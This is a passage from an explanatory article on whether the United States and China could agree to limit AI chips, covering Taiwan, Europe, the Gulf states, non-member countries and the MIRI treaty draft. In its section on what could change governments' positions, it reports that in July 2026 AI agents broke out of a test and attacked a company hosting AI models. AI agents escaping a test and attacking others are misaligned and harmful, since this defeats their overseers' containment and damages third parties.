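Trump also said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super". This was a change, since he had argued that regulation would help China win, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he gave no details. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times report, describes Trump as open to "reasonable" rules as long as they don't destroy trillions of dollars of value. At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, he also told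 reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

A president who believes that will find it hard to give up a ten-to-one lead. Bessent has also said clearly that the United States must stay ahead, and he described American models as the best defense against dangerous Chinese ones. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. The two governments have so far increased both their cooperation on warnings and their competition over hardware, and neither has publicly proposed declaring, limiting or destroying chips.

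### Taiwan, Europe and the Gulf

Even an agreement between the American and Chinese presidents would need Taiwan's cooperation, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips. China claims Taiwan as its territory and would probably refuse to sign a treaty with it as an equal. Taiwan isn't a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but for decades it has admitted the agency's nuclear inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States. A chip treaty could copy this arrangement, although Taiwan would surely resist admitting Chinese officials to its most valuable factories.

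Taiwan would also have much to lose from a limit on production. Chips are its most important industry, and many Taiwanese think the world's dependence on them helps to deter a Chinese attack. Its government might therefore ask for a binding promise to defend Taiwan, like the security guarantee Ukraine sought without success, but Beijing would find that very hard to accept. Kokotajlo gave a conflict over Taiwan as his example of how Plan A could collapse after it had begun.

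Friedman expects South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union to bargain as well, over technology, exemptions and money. The Netherlands has unusual leverage through ASML, but the MIRI draft would not initially give it a seat on the council. The Dutch government would therefore have to restrict one of its largest companies under rules it could not vote on. Adding the European Union to the council might solve this, but it would also give the United States or China one more party to persuade.

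Gulf states would bargain mainly as hosts of data centers. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, about four times what the computing equipment at Colossus 2 draws. A treaty would require the Emirati government to admit Chinese inspectors and perhaps to let some of the chips leave the country. A state that had spent heavily to get advanced AI hardware would probably want something in return, such as a guaranteed share of computing time.

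Trump may make foreign countries that host data centers less important. On November 20 he said he would not allow American companies to build data centers outside the country, and KJZZ reports that he announced penalties for those that try. If he carried this out, more of the world's new chips would be under direct American jurisdiction, which would simplify inspections. The ban would also rule out Plan A's safeguard of putting new American data centers within China's reach.

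### States that stay out

About 18% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 is outside the United States and China. If the same share applied to all AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, these other countries had about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as China. MIRI therefore considers it vital that every country with very large numbers of chips join. A single reckless project outside the treaty could cause the catastrophe that members had given up their own progress to prevent.

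Under MIRI's proposal, the coalition would offer members access to its computing clusters and help poorer members with the costs. Countries that refused to join would lose access to new chips and chipmaking machines, and members would ban imports of their AI services. If China, the United States and their close allies joined, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art chips. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out.

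Researchers can move more easily than factories, and if a few leading ones went to a country outside the treaty, they could improve its algorithms enough to make up for some of the missing hardware. MIRI proposes forbidding members' citizens from helping with banned research anywhere, paying former AI developers to do safer work, and discouraging travel to countries running forbidden projects. It expects that better algorithms alone would take many years to offset the coalition's advantage in chips.

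MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat a state that seeks forbidden technology. These examples are not very reassuring, because North Korea built its bomb despite the sanctions. Its case did show other countries the consequences of defiance, and an AI project that depended on imported chips would be easier to cut off from supplies. But threats of attack would be much less credible against Russia, which has few AI chips and thousands of nuclear weapons.

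India may be a more informative case than the United States or China. It never joined the NPT, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty lets only five countries keep nuclear weapons. A treaty that froze each country's share of AI hardware at today's level would invite the same complaint. Kokotajlo argues that AI is already set to concentrate power in the United States and that a few Chinese followers do little to reassure India. Plan A would publish research, which would offer India more than the access to other countries' computers proposed in the MIRI draft, but the research would also help a secret project.

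### What could change the governments' positions

A serious accident is the most obvious event that could bring states to agree. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18%, according to the Lawfare interview. He cut his estimate for a race with no slowdown from 30% to 20%, but most of that difference went to outcomes other than Plan A, such as slowing American companies slightly while trying to stay ahead of China. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he expects AI mistakes to cost lives repeatedly until a catastrophic one forces governments to reconsider.

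Pressure inside the United States could matter as much. In the November midterm elections, voters from both parties opposed unlimited data center growth. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has since called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Kokotajlo also said that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for the government to be able to slow development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

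He now regrets that Plan A's scenario puts the deal with China before serious domestic rules. He thinks a government that had already begun regulating its own data centers would find it easier to reach an agreement, because it would at least have the legal power to do what it promised. American hawks, however, say that the United States can't restrain its companies until China does the same.

A shift in the balance of computing power would make one side more willing to agree and the other less. If Huawei caught up faster than expected, Washington would have more reason to bargain away its lead while it still had one, and Beijing would have less reason to make concessions in return. If new export controls widened the gap, China might want a deal more but trust American motives less.

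Trump and Xi plan to meet again on December 14 and 15, at the G20 summit near Miami. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German preview for investors, lists trade, AI regulation and tensions over Taiwan among the subjects.

According to the same preview, parts of the two countries' trade truce expire on January 10, 2027, and from December 29 China will require licenses to export certain robots. If the truce lapses, both governments will probably tighten controls on technology, and it will be harder to discuss chips as a safety problem. If it holds, they could put the "joint guardrails" in writing. A commitment to exchange lists of their largest data centers would go further than anything they have announced, without requiring either country to give up any chips.
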